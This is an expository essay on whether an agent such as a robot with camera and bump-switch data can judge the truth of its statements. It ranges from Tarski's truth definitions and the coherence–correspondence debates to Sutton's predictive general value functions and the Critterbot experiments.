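# Whether an agent can judge the truth of symbolic statements from its sensory and motor data alone

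## The agent, its data and the theories of truth

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in signals through sensors and acts by sending signals to motors. People, animals and robots are agents in this sense, and so is a program with one cable for input and another for output. These signals are an agent's only contact with its surroundings. When light falls on a camera or a retina, the rest of the system receives only a pattern of voltages or nerve impulses. If the agent also has sentences in its head or memory that describe its surroundings, can it tell from the signals alone which of them are true? This question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of beliefs. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several methods, including checking predictions, counting evidence, and looking for the theory that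 best explains the signals.

A simple robot makes the question concrete. It has wheels, a forward-facing camera, and a bump sensor, which is a switch behind the front bumper that closes when something presses on it. Several times a second, its program receives an image from the camera and a single bit from the switch, and sends a command to the wheels. The program keeps a time-ordered record of every image, bit and command. This record is the sensorimotor stream, and the robot has no other data. The robot also has an internal language, with symbols and rules for combining them into symbolic statements that can be true or false, such as "there is a wall ahead".

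Suppose a copy of the program, the twin, runs on a computer in another building and is connected to a simulator. The simulator computes and sends the signals that the robot's camera and switch would have produced, and adjusts the next image whenever the twin sends a wheel command. The twin therefore has the same stream as the robot, bit for bit, and because it runs the same program, it also has the same sentences in memory. The robot is rolling towards a brick wall, but there is no wall in front of the twin. Philosophers disagree on whether the twin's word "wall" refers to walls at all or to something in the simulator, but on the plain reading its sentence "there is a wall ahead" is false and the robot's is true. Any procedure that takes only the stream as input has to return the same verdict in both cases.

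How much this matters depends on the statement. Statements of logic and mathematics, such as "if there is a wall ahead, then there is a wall or a door ahead" and "there is no largest prime number", have the same truth value for the robot and the twin, as they would in any surroundings.

Statements about the agent's own stream also come out the same for both. "The bump switch has closed three times in the past minute" is one, and the program can check it by searching its record, provided that the record is intact. "If I drive forward for two seconds, the switch will close" is another, and here the program has to drive forward and wait. (If it turns left instead, it loses the chance to check that particular prediction.)

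The robot can be right and the twin wrong on identical data only when the statement is about the world, such as "there is a wall ahead" or "the wall is made of brick".

### What a definition of truth supplies

The truth condition of a statement is what has to be the case for the statement to be true. The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, wrote down truth conditions in a form so plain that it can look empty:

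"snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Tarski required any adequate definition of truth for a language to imply an equivalence for every sentence of the language. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The quotation marks on the left make a name for the sentence, while the same words on the right are about snow. Similarly, the robot's sentence "there is a wall ahead" is true if and only if there is a wall ahead. Tarski excluded words like "this" and "here" from the languages he treated because what they refer to changes with the occasion. "Ahead" has the same problem, so the robot's sentence must strictly be short for something like "there is a wall within one metre of Robot 7's front bumper at noon on 1 March 2024".

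A language with "or" and "not" has infinitely many sentences, so nobody can simply list the equivalences. Tarski's solution was to define truth for the simplest sentences and then build upwards. *Truth* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a toy version with four clauses, and it carries over to the robot easily:

- "There is a wall ahead" is true if and only if there is a wall ahead.
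- "The light is on" is true if and only if the light is on.
- A sentence "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
- A sentence "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.

These clauses fix the truth condition of every sentence the robot can build from the two simple ones. But the clauses for the simple sentences only restate each sentence without its quotation marks. The philosopher Hartry Field objected in 1972 that Tarski had not explained what makes a word such as "snow" refer to snow.

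Tarski did not think that the schema determines when anyone should assert anything. It requires only that whoever asserts that snow is white also be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true. Realists, who think that the world exists independently of minds, can accept the schema, and so can idealists, who think that reality is in some way mental. Tarski mentions a survey in which only 15 percent agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" for them, while 90 percent agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. So people seem to accept the schema more readily than a definition of truth that mentions reality.

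The robot lacks a test of truth, a procedure for finding out whether a statement is true. A definition of truth need not include one. In *Truth and Proof*, a 1969 article for general readers, Tarski illustrated this with a sentence from school geometry, that the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point. By the definition, the sentence is true if the bisectors always meet in one point and false if they do not, but finding out which requires geometry. Tarski did not consider this a defect, since the definitions of "atom" and "gene" don't include a recognition procedure either.

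### What an agent can settle by proof

In mathematics, an agent can test a statement without senses by checking a formal proof of it. In Tarski's account, a formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last is the sentence to prove. The rules refer only to the shapes of sentences. One of them, modus ponens, allows the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", whatever p and q are about. A robot with its camera and switch unplugged could therefore check every line. For Tarski, the remaining doubt concerns the few axioms and whether the few rules ever lead from truth to falsehood.

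On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the exported proof step by step. Two other tools had confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the communities' shared library of mathematics.

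According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. So the checkers established that the hypothesis follows from those axioms. A person who doubted the axioms would need some other argument to accept the hypothesis.

Proof-checking programs can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. That proof is relative to set theory, so the checker still requires trust, but in a different set of axioms.

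No proof checker can determine whether the formal sentence expresses what number theorists mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts to vet that.

Logic also limits proof. Tarski showed that a consistent language with the ordinary laws of logic and enough arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of the language.

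1. Give every sentence of the language a number. Formulas about numbers can then serve as formulas about sentences.
2. Suppose that some formula True(n) holds of exactly the numbers of true sentences. Then for every sentence S, True(the number of S) holds if and only if S.
3. Using the arithmetic in the language, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "not True(the number of L)". This is a formal version of the ancient liar paradox, the sentence that declares itself false.
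4. Put L in place of S in step 2. It follows that True(the number of L) holds if and only if it does not hold, which is a contradiction. So there is no such formula.

Unlike truth, provability can be expressed in arithmetic, because the rules of proof refer only to the shapes of sentences and "n is the number of a provable sentence" can therefore be translated. So provability cannot be the same as truth. If the axioms are true and the rules are sound, everything provable is true, so some true sentences must have no proof from those axioms. An agent can prove more of them by adding axioms, but Tarski noted that the same argument applies to the enlarged theory.

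The theorem rules out a universal test that a robot could use to judge the truth of its own sentences. Arithmetic can describe what any program will output on any input, so a program that correctly sorted even the arithmetical sentences into true and false would supply the formula that the theorem excludes.

The robot can still judge sentences one at a time. It can also have a complete definition of truth for a limited part of its language, such as a thousand sentences about walls and doors, as long as it states the definition in a richer language that contains that part. If the second language is not rich enough to define truth for the first, Tarski allowed adding "true" as an undefined word and writing axioms for it. In some weaker theories, such as elementary geometry, the provable sentences and the true ones may be the same.

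The theorem also does not depend on an agent's sensors. It would apply equally to an agent that could see every wall in the universe without error, so it does not show that the robot cannot know about the wall in front of it.

### Three theories of truth

Tarski's schema does not specify what truth consists in. Philosophers have defended three main views on this question, and each has different implications for the robot and its twin.

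On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it agrees with how things are. Some versions require each true statement to match a fact. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also counts looser versions, on which truth is some relation between a statement and a portion of reality. On all of these versions, the truth of "there is a wall ahead" depends on the corridor. The robot's sentence is true and the twin's, on the plain reading, is false, but nothing in either memory indicates this difference.

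According to the coherence theory of truth, a statement's truth consists in its fitting into a suitable system of statements. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the truth conditions of a statement are then other statements, whereas for correspondence theorists they are objective features of the world. Fitting in has to mean more than consistency, because "the far side of the wall is green" and "the far side of the wall is red" may each be consistent with everything in the robot's memory, but they cannot both be true. Coherence theorists therefore require something stronger, such as that the system entails the statement, or that the statement and the system help to explain each other.

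Coherence theorists also have to say which system of beliefs counts. If it is the agent's own stock of sentences, "there is a wall ahead" gets the same verdict for the robot and the twin, because their memories are the same. Most coherence theorists mean a larger system, perhaps the largest consistent set of beliefs that people now hold, or what people would believe at the limit of inquiry. A larger system might include the beliefs of the technicians who run the simulator, and then the twin's sentence could be false. But the twin has no more access to the technicians' beliefs than to the corridor. A coherence theory gives an agent a usable test only if the agent can inspect the relevant system.

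Pragmatic theories tie truth to inquiry and action. The main early versions came from three American philosophers. For Charles Sanders Peirce, a true belief is one that investigation would settle on if pursued far enough. William James connected truth with usefulness, and John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", which a claim gains through sound inquiry. James's version treats the robot and the twin alike, because acting on "there is a wall ahead" keeps the switch open in both cases. On Peirce's version, much depends on who is investigating. If the simulator never makes an error, the twin's inquiries will never discover the simulator, but a visitor to the building could do so by following a cable.

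These theories are easily confused with the tests that resemble them. *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrows the philosopher Richard Kirkham's distinction between the project of saying what it is for a statement to be true and the project of finding a sign by which to judge whether it probably is. The encyclopedia places pragmatic theories nearer to the second project, and James in particular tended to blur the two.

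The coherence theory of justification is the view that a belief is reasonable to hold because it fits together with other beliefs, whatever truth is. A person can accept that view and still think that truth is correspondence. Coherence would then be a good but fallible test of truth, as the philosopher Nicholas Rescher saw it. Others have argued that anyone who takes coherence as the test of truth must also take it as the definition.

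### The sensors as the link

Textbooks of artificial intelligence say that sensors connect an agent's sentences with the world. For example, the designer programs the agent to store the sentence "bump now" whenever the switch closes. In their account, this process of sensing and sentence-building gives the sentence its meaning and guarantees that it is true whenever it is in memory. General rules, such as "walls cause bumps", come from learning, which can go wrong, so the textbooks offer only grounds for optimism that they are true.

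This is a reasonable description of how to build a robot, but it has gaps as an account of how the robot could judge its sentences. The first gap is in the guarantee. If "bump now" means that the switch has closed, the sentence is true whenever the program stores it, for both the robot and its twin. But it is then a statement about the stream, and leaves open whether anything exists outside the stream. If it means that something solid has touched the bumper, it is a statement about the world and is no longer guaranteed to be true, since a short circuit can close the switch and a simulator can send the bit without a switch.

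Learning alone does not enable the robot to judge statements about the world. From its record, the robot can learn that when a patch of brick texture grows to fill the image and the wheels keep turning, the switch soon closes. This is a regularity among images, commands and bits. The twin learns it from the same data and uses it with equal success. To conclude "there is a wall ahead", the program also needs a claim about what produces such images and bits. That claim is itself a statement about the world, and it is no easier to check than the one about the wall.

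The textbook account also takes the designer's point of view. An engineer standing in the corridor can look at the wall, read the robot's memory and confirm that the two agree, whereas the robot can only read its memory. A second camera watching the first would only add more images to the stream. The engineer is better placed than the robot to make this comparison, but she too sees the wall through light on her retina.

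## The argument that beliefs cannot be compared with the world

Because even the engineer has to rely on her own perceptions, some philosophers have doubted the correspondence theory. Joshua Rasmussen describes the worry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018): you can't get outside your own mind to see things as they are, so you could never know whether a proposition corresponds to them. The argument has the following steps.

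1. To know that a statement corresponds to a fact, an agent has to compare the statement with the fact.
2. An agent can compare a statement only with other states of its own, such as beliefs, memories and perceptions.
3. So an agent can never know that a statement corresponds to a fact.
4. Agents do know that some statements are true.
5. So truth is not correspondence. It must be something an agent can check, namely whether the statement coheres with the agent's other states.

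Bertrand Russell rejected the coherence theory of truth. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, he traced the theory partly to the feeling that, if truth is a relation to something outside thought, "thought can never know when truth has been attained".

The argument depends on the claim that agents know some truths. A sceptic who denies this can accept the first three lines and keep the correspondence theory, but must then hold that nobody ever knows a truth about the world.

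### Neurath's machine and Schlick's cathedral

The best-known dispute over this argument took place in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to put all knowledge on a scientific footing. Its early members mostly shared Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a true statement pictures a fact. According to Carl Hempel's *On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth* (1935), the sociologist Otto Neurath first raised doubts about this view, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap then made Neurath's ideas more precise. Hempel sided with them.

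The quarrel was about protocol sentences, the reports of observation with which a science begins. In a 1932 paper included in the anthology *Logical Positivism*, Neurath described what scientists do with a new sentence. They compare it with the system of sentences they already have, not with the world. If it conflicts with the system, they can discard it, as they would "In Africa lions sing only in major scales". Or they can accept it, change the system to make everything consistent again, and call the sentence true.

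Neurath treated protocol sentences the same way. He imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he perceived only a table in the room at 3:16, and with his right hand that he perceived only a bird. The system cannot keep both reports, even if nobody can tell which one to drop. Neurath then imagined a sorting machine that runs on the laws and factual sentences accepted so far. A bell rings if someone throws in a protocol sentence that contradicts them. People then have to replace that sentence or rebuild the machine, and it makes no difference whose sentence it was.

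He applied the same idea to a single person over time. He wrote that Robinson Crusoe's notes from yesterday have the same relation to Crusoe today as the notes of his companion Friday. The robot is in Crusoe's position, because when its program looks up whether the bump switch closed a minute ago, it reads a stored bit that could have changed since.

Moritz Schlick, the Circle's leader, replied in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that on this view a fairy story is as true as a chemistry textbook, as long as the storyteller avoids contradicting himself. The storyteller could set the tale on a distant star, where nobody can make observations that conflict with it, but Schlick pointed out that he could also demand that everyone else adjust their statements to fit his. They couldn't object that they had observed otherwise, because the view treats a report of an observation as a sentence like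 any other, which can be rejected.

Schlick thought that what matters about a statement is its origin. The sentences in science books agree with one another because they derive from observation, he argued, and coherence theorists had overlooked this because they considered no other kind of sentence. He asked what he would do if all his books and teachers agreed with one another but contradicted much of what he saw. Under Neurath's procedure, he would have to give up his own reports, because the others far outnumber them. Schlick said he would instead exclaim, "What I see, I see!" and keep his own reports.

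If an agent has no data except its own stream, Schlick seems to be right about the extreme case. A robot learns what other robots and technicians report only through its camera or some other input. If it rejected everything from its sensors because other observers disagreed, it would also have to reject the news that they disagreed. Carnap had similarly argued that a person can use someone else's protocol only by first recording that he sees a piece of writing. Neurath answered that a person has to read his own old protocols in the same way. He was right, so no single stored report is beyond doubt. The robot could reasonably ignore one closure of its switch if a hundred later readings and a technician's note all pointed to a short circuit.

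Schlick agreed that written reports can be wrong. He attributed the certainty he was after to the fleeting judgement a person makes at the moment of observing, which, strictly speaking, nobody can write down. Lewis (1991), in *Hidden Agendas*, explains that once such a judgement has led someone to accept or reject a claim, it becomes a hypothesis like any other. So it's hard to see how a lasting body of knowledge could rest on it. A program, for instance, can't reason from a sentence it can't store.

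At the end of this dispute, Schlick answered the claim that statements can be compared only with statements. He said he could take a sentence in his Baedeker guidebook about the number of spires on a certain cathedral, stand in front of the cathedral, and check it. According to Lewis, Schlick's opponents reportedly found a "detestable metaphysics" in this, and he accused them of relativism.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. In 1910, Schlick had explained verification using the discovery of Neptune. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from Newton's law and the irregular orbit of Uranus that there should be a planet at a certain place. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and judged that he saw one. Schlick held that the verification consisted in the two judgements being identical, so he too was comparing one statement with another. But he also held that Galle's judgement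 needed no further check, because it expressed what Galle was seeing. The two sides therefore disagreed only about the step from seeing the cathedral to judging how many spires it has.

### Whether looking is comparing

Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, later took a middle position on that step. He thought "comparison" was the wrong word, because people compare two things in some respect that both have, such as colour, size or number of parts, and a sentence and a desk are not alike in that way. The logician Gottlob Frege had made a stronger version of this complaint in 1918, which *A Brief History of Truth*, by Candlish and Damnjanovic, quotes. Frege said that one could compare an idea with a thing only if the thing were also an idea, and that if the two then corresponded perfectly, they would be the same thing.

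Carnap used the word "confrontation" for checking a sentence against the facts. For example, he stands near his desk in good light and accepts the sentence "There is a key on my desk" if he sees a key, and rejects it if he sees none. He called this operation indispensable because there would be no confirmation without it. He considered checking the sentence against others he already accepts a secondary operation, which serves mostly to remove sentences that don't fit with the rest. Neurath's sorting machine performs only this secondary operation. But Carnap shared Neurath's worry that talk of comparing statements with "reality" can lead people to imagine a world already divided into facts before anyone chooses a language to describe it.

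The claim that agents compare statements only with their own states is true of the last stage, inside the program, but false if it means that nothing outside the agent affects the result. Suppose that a cook weighs flour for a recipe that calls for 500 grams and compares the number on the scale with the number on the page. Strictly, she has compared two numbers, but she has also checked the flour, because the flour moved the scale. In the same way, the robot's program compares a sentence with an image, and if there is a wall in front of the camera, it has checked the wall.

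Defenders of the argument will point to the twin, which has no wall to check. That case shows that an agent can't tell from the inside whether a given act of looking has reached a wall, but not that looking never does. Similarly, the cook can't tell a good scale from a faulty one by looking at the display, but she still finds out how much flour she has when the scale is good. Philosophers disagree about whether she *knows* the weight without first ruling out a fault. Anyone who insists that she must rule out every possible fault will find the comparison argument persuasive, but most of the knowledge that the argument assumes in its fourth line would also fail that standard.

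### Whether knowing requires comparing

Carnap also had a reply to the claim that knowing a truth requires an extra act of comparison. He asked readers to consider four sentences:

- The substance in this vessel is alcohol.
- The sentence "the substance in this vessel is alcohol" is true.
- X knows that the substance in this vessel is alcohol.
- X knows that the sentence "the substance in this vessel is alcohol" is true.

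By Tarski's schema, the first two sentences have the same factual content, as do the last two. But the second and third differ, since the liquid may be alcohol without X or anyone else knowing it. Carnap thought that many writers, including Neurath, had confused truth with knowledge. Truth also doesn't depend on the date, whereas a sentence can be well confirmed on Monday and poorly confirmed on Friday.

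Any evidence that the liquid is alcohol is therefore equally strong evidence that the sentence is true. A chemist who has tested the liquid doesn't also need to compare the sentence with it.

Some of Carnap's opponents wanted to give up the word "true" for statements about the physical world because nobody can ever be absolutely certain that it applies. Carnap agreed that nobody can, but replied that nobody can be absolutely certain that a liquid is alcohol either, so by the same rule chemists would have to give up the word "alcohol". He proposed a more lenient rule that allows both words, since it only requires that observations could at least partly confirm sentences that apply them.

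A correspondence theorist could object that Carnap's sense of "true" is too thin, and that knowing a sentence is true in Tarski's sense doesn't amount to knowing that it *corresponds* to anything. That may be right, but then the argument has a different gap. An agent might know that "there is a wall ahead" is true without knowing what its truth consists in, even if that is correspondence, just as people knew there was water in their wells long before anyone knew that water is H₂O.

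The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler form of the argument, which it attributes to Hempel and Neurath among others. The argument's premise is the coherence theory of justification, and its conclusion is that people can know only that a proposition coheres with their beliefs, not that it corresponds to reality. Even if this is right, the proposition may still correspond to reality. A correspondence theorist can accept that some truths are unknowable, or can hold, as Donald Davidson did, that coherence is a good sign of correspondence.

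James Young tried to close the gap in 1995 with a claim about meaning. On his account, a sentence's truth conditions are the conditions in which speakers make a practice of asserting it, and they can do this only in conditions they recognise as justifying it. If they recognise only conditions in which the sentence coheres with their beliefs, then that coherence is its truth condition. This is a much better argument because it concerns what statements mean, not just what people can know. But it still depends on the premise that speakers recognise nothing except coherence among beliefs, and somebody who learns the word "wall" by being led up to walls seems to recognise something else.

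The argument doesn't quite establish a coherence theory of justification either. The states with which an agent compares its statements include perceptions, and a perception need not be a belief. For instance, the robot's reason for writing "bump now" is the bit from its bump switch, which is not a sentence and can't contradict one. The argument does support a weaker claim, that an agent's reasons for a belief always reach it through its own states.

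### Blanshard's argument from the test to the thing

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard gave a different argument for the coherence theory in 1939. He assumed that coherence is the test of truth. If truth were correspondence, he reasoned, coherence could not be the test, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches an outside reality. He concluded that truth must be coherence.

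Rescher replied in 1973 that this argument works only if the test is infallible. He took coherence to be a fallible test, which should sometimes give the wrong result. The robot's bump switch is also a fallible test of whether the robot is touching a wall, and nobody concludes that touching a wall consists in the switch closing.

Rescher's reply defeats the argument as stated, but some of Blanshard's worry survives. An engineer can measure how reliable the switch is by pushing the robot into a hundred walls and counting how often the switch closes, because she can see each contact without relying on the switch. No one has a comparable way to find out how often whole systems of coherent beliefs match the world, because any result would be another belief in the system. Candlish and Damnjanovic describe Blanshard as asking what reason there is to think that making our beliefs coherent will lead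 us to grasp the nature of reality, if these are two different goals.

Whether coherence among beliefs makes them more likely to be true is a fair question, and partly one for probability theory. The question is about how well coherence works as a test of truth. Defining truth as coherence would make the test reliable only by definition, just as defining fire as whatever sets off a smoke alarm would make the alarm perfectly reliable.

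Besides defining truth, Blanshard believed that a fully coherent system of judgements would in the end be identical with reality. In *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, Candlish and Damnjanovic therefore argue that he and the British idealists he followed held that a true thought is identical with what it is about, which is not the coherence theory found in textbooks. Anyone who accepts this view of reality need not worry that a fully coherent system might fail to match the facts, but few philosophers now accept it.

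### Too many coherent systems

Russell's main objection to the coherence theory, which dates from 1907, is that one can build a coherent whole out of false propositions. Such a whole could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", and the theory would then count this as true, although William Stubbs was a highly respectable Anglican bishop who was not hanged. In *Truth and Falsehood*, Russell gave the example of a novelist who invents a past for the world that fits everything we know but is quite different from the real past. He added a case from philosophy, that life might be one long dream. Years later, in *The Analysis of Mind*, he made the same point by saying that a consistent fairy tale is not the truth, "however elaborate it may be".

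Russell also noticed that coherence depends on logic. Two statements cohere only if both can be true together, and judging that requires the law of contradiction. If we suppose that law is false, nothing is incoherent with anything else. So coherence can't be what makes the laws of logic true. Russell still accepted coherence as a test of truth, and often an important one, once some truths are already known.

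Coherence theorists have a good reply to the Bishop Stubbs objection. They require coherence with a system that people actually believe, and nobody believes the one in which Stubbs is a murderer. Blanshard and his allies added that the standards for admitting a belief are part of the system and grow stricter as inquiry goes on, so a novelist can't meet them merely by avoiding contradictions.

The reply handles the case of the novelist, but it has trouble with sincere disagreement. Two robots might explore different halves of a building, and one might come to believe that the locked room between the halves is empty while the other comes to believe that it is full of crates. Each belief fits well with the rest of that robot's memory. If each robot's own system of beliefs determines what is true, the room is both empty and full. If only the larger system does, the room's contents depend on which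 robot has the bigger memory.

Ralph Walker raised a deeper difficulty in 1989. The reply relies on the claim that people believe a certain set of propositions, S. What makes that claim true? If it is true because people believe that they believe S, the same question arises about this further belief, and a fictional system can contain the sentence "this system is believed" as easily as a real one can. If it is true because people simply believe S, then this one statement is true because of a fact.

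Young replied that a coherence theorist can admit that there is such a fact, while holding that the truth condition of "S is believed" is coherence with the system rather than that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a viable defence, and it is consistent. But it is odd, because the theory now needs a fact about what people believe to choose the system, and the reason for adopting the theory was supposed to be that we have no access to facts. Russell had complained in 1907 that the coherence theory relies on a more ordinary notion of truth that it can't explain, and this looks like an instance.

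The coherence theory also has the opposite problem, that too few statements come out true. Jane Austen wrote some exact number of sentences on November 17, 1807. No statement of that number coheres with anyone's beliefs, and probably none ever will, so on most versions of the theory no such statement is true. Coherence theorists correctly answer that the objection assumes a statement can be true without cohering with any set of beliefs, which they deny. But denying this means accepting that there is no exact number of sentences that Austen wrote that day, and most people will find that much harder to believe than the correspondence theory.

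### The dispute on LessWrong

Many of the same arguments reappeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Its founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defended the correspondence theory, which holds that a belief is true if it matches the world, and compared beliefs to a map of a territory. He illustrated the theory with a test from child psychology. Sally puts her marble away and leaves, and while she is out Anne moves it. Sally's belief about where the marble is stops being true, although nothing in Sally's head has changed. Yudkowsky argued that beliefs come to match the world through cause and effect. Light travels from the marble to the eye and affects the brain, so anyone who wants an accurate map has to go and look.

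*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, a post on the forum, presents the comparison argument in terms of models. When people say that a drawing puts a scar on the wrong side of a face, they are comparing the drawing with what they see. When psychologists say that two colours look the same to their subjects but are really different, they are comparing what the subjects see with the readings of an instrument. According to the post, people in both cases are comparing one model with another that they are treating as transparent for the moment, and nobody ever compares a model with the world.

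Unlike Neurath, this author did not think coherence was enough for truth. A mind floating in a void could hallucinate models that fit one another perfectly, and it would be absurd to say that it had found the truth. The author also did not think that appealing to the causes of beliefs could save the correspondence theory. The Sun partly caused Ptolemy's beliefs about its motion, yet they were wrong. To tell which causes produce accurate beliefs, one would again need to see the world without a model. The author ended up with a pragmatism like William James's, which ties truth to usefulness. In this view, the world comes in only as whatever frustrates someone who uses a bad model.

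The point about Ptolemy is sound, since a belief about the Sun can be caused by the Sun and still be false. But the original argument also applies to the pragmatist solution. The author suggests testing several models of how to stay alive by having a group of people follow each one for 30 days and then checking which group has the most survivors. Somebody has to count the survivors, and by the author's own account the count is another model. One commenter objected that seeing whether an action has succeeded means comparing an expectation with a perception of the result. If that counts as testing a model against the world, then so does looking at a face to see which side the scar is on. The same commenter asked why being unable to prove that a statement corresponds to reality should count against defining truth as correspondence. Carnap had drawn the same distinction between defining truth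 and proving that a statement is true.

Another post, *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, objects that correspondence makes an unnecessary assumption. To say that true beliefs match a territory, we have to assume that a territory exists before we have any way to tell whether it does. The post proposes dropping this assumption and calling beliefs true to the extent that they predict what we experience. If people want to keep the metaphor, the map is their predictions and the territory is their experience.

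This standard is attractive for an agent that has only a sensorimotor stream, because the agent can check its predictions against the stream, however it scores them. But it changes what the agent's sentences are about. The twin's predictions succeed as often as the robot's, so by this standard "there is a wall ahead" is as true for the twin as for the robot, whether or not there is a wall.

The saving in assumptions is also smaller than it looks. A correspondence theorist can define a true statement about walls as one that matches the walls without assuming that any walls exist. If there were none, "there is a wall ahead" would be false.

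In the comments, a critic of the post used the example of the Game of Life, a mathematical toy world in which each square of a grid is on or off and fixed rules determine what happens next. A large enough grid could contain patterns that compute and observe. No such creature could ever write down the state of every square, but it could correctly say that a complete list of which squares are on exists, and it could be very confident that the list always obeys the rules. The post's author replied that the creature had only inferred the list from inside its world and would be unwise to base its reasoning on it. The critic answered that this was a reason to be less certain about the list, but did not mean that there was no list.

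## Testing a statement by predicting what will be sensed

The idea that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience has a more precise version in artificial intelligence. It comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. In 2001, Sutton proposed a verification principle: an AI system can create and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its mistakes. (The Vienna Circle also had a verification principle, but it was about which sentences have meaning.)

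Verifying a sentence is much harder than storing it. Sutton (2001) pointed out that "there is a book on the table" takes a few words to write, but checking even part of it involves the sights and touches of picking up a book. Robots of the time had visual routines for recognising doorways, but if a robot labelled something a doorway and then failed to get through it, its program did not treat the label as a mistake. Sutton proposed attaching a test to the concept. For example, a robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can use the result to correct its chair detector. Strictly, thedetector would then detect things the robot can sit on, including a low wall.

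Sutton (2000) had already described a form for such tests, in which a prediction depends on the state in which the agent makes it, a way of behaving, and an event that marks when to check. Suppose the statement is that a bus will come to the street corner within an hour. To test it, the agent goes to the corner and waits until the bus comes or the hour is up, and nobody else has to judge whether the statement was true. Sutton contrasted this with giving the bus a one-in-six chance of arriving in each ten-minute slot. Those six probabilities alone don't show that a bus is certain to come in the last five minutes if none has come in the first 55.

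### General value functions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A general value function is a precise question about the future stream: what total of a chosen signal will follow if the agent behaves in a given way until a given stopping point? It has four parts:

- The policy gives the probability of each action in each state.
- The stopping rule gives the probability that the run continues when the agent arrives in a state.
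- The running signal is a number to add at every step.
- The final signal is a number to add once, when the run stops.

If a run starts at step 0 and stops at step T, its total, which Sutton and colleagues call the return, is

G = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) + z(T),

where r(k) is the running signal at step k and z(T) is the final signal. Chance can affect the run, so the same question can have different returns on different occasions. The true answer is therefore the expected value of G, which is the average over all the ways the run could go from a given state and first action. The agent has only a learned approximation. Sutton and colleagues call this approximation true, "or more precisely, accurate", to the extent that it matches the true answer. One measure they suggest is the squared difference, averaged over some selection of states and actions.

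For the robot with the bump switch, the question might be this:

- Policy: drive forward.
- Stopping rule: a bump ends the run, and after any step without a bump the run continues with probability 0.9.
- Running signal: always 0.
- Final signal: 1 if the run ended with a bump, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot would meet a wall on the fifth step. The run scores 1 only if it lasts through the four steps before that, so the true answer is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66. If the program answered 0.60, it was off by about 0.06, and if it answered 0.95, it was off by about 0.29. The true answer is 1 for a wall on the first step, about 0.14 for a wall on the twentieth, and 0 if there is nothing to hit. So the number measures how close the nearest obstacle is, in the robot's steps.

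Instead of actually stopping at random, the robot can drive until the switch closes, count the four steps without a bump, and calculate the answer. A designer who wants a yes-or-no statement can set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, "there is an obstacle ahead" would be true if the switch would close within seven steps.

The program can learn before it reaches the wall. Suppose it answers 0.60, drives one step without a bump, and now answers 0.729, which is correct because it will hit the wall on the fourth step from there. The run had a 0.9 chance of continuing, so the new answer implies that the previous one should have been 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, and the program can raise it accordingly. This method, temporal-difference learning, compares one prediction with another, much as Neurath thought scientists compare sentences with sentences. But the prediction just before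 the wall has to match the signal from the switch, and corrections spread backwards from there. A program that always answered 0 would find no disagreement among its answers until the first bump.

One prediction can also be part of the question that another answers. Sutton and colleagues suggest learning the concept "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high bump reading within a few seconds of random movement. A second prediction could then answer whether the robot will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end, with the first prediction's output there as its final signal. Abstract concepts can be built up this way, but errors carry over from one prediction to the next. If the first prediction is wrong in some corner of the building, the second can predict the first's output there perfectly and still be wrong about whether an obstacle is near.

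### The Critterbot experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested their method on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields, nearby objects and the state of its motors. In their design, Horde, each question has its own small learning program, called a demon, and all the demons learn from the same stream of data.

In the first experiment, a demon learned to predict how many time steps, each about 30 milliseconds long, remained before the robot reached an obstacle. The robot drove forward, reversed and rested in turn in front of a wall. The demon divided the front infrared sensor's readings into 26 ranges and learned a prediction for each. In the three ranges that Sutton and colleagues plotted, its predictions came close to the actual number of steps. The robot counted as having reached an obstacle when the infrared reading passed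 a fixed threshold, so the demon was directly predicting when the reading would pass that threshold, and only indirectly when the robot would reach the wall.

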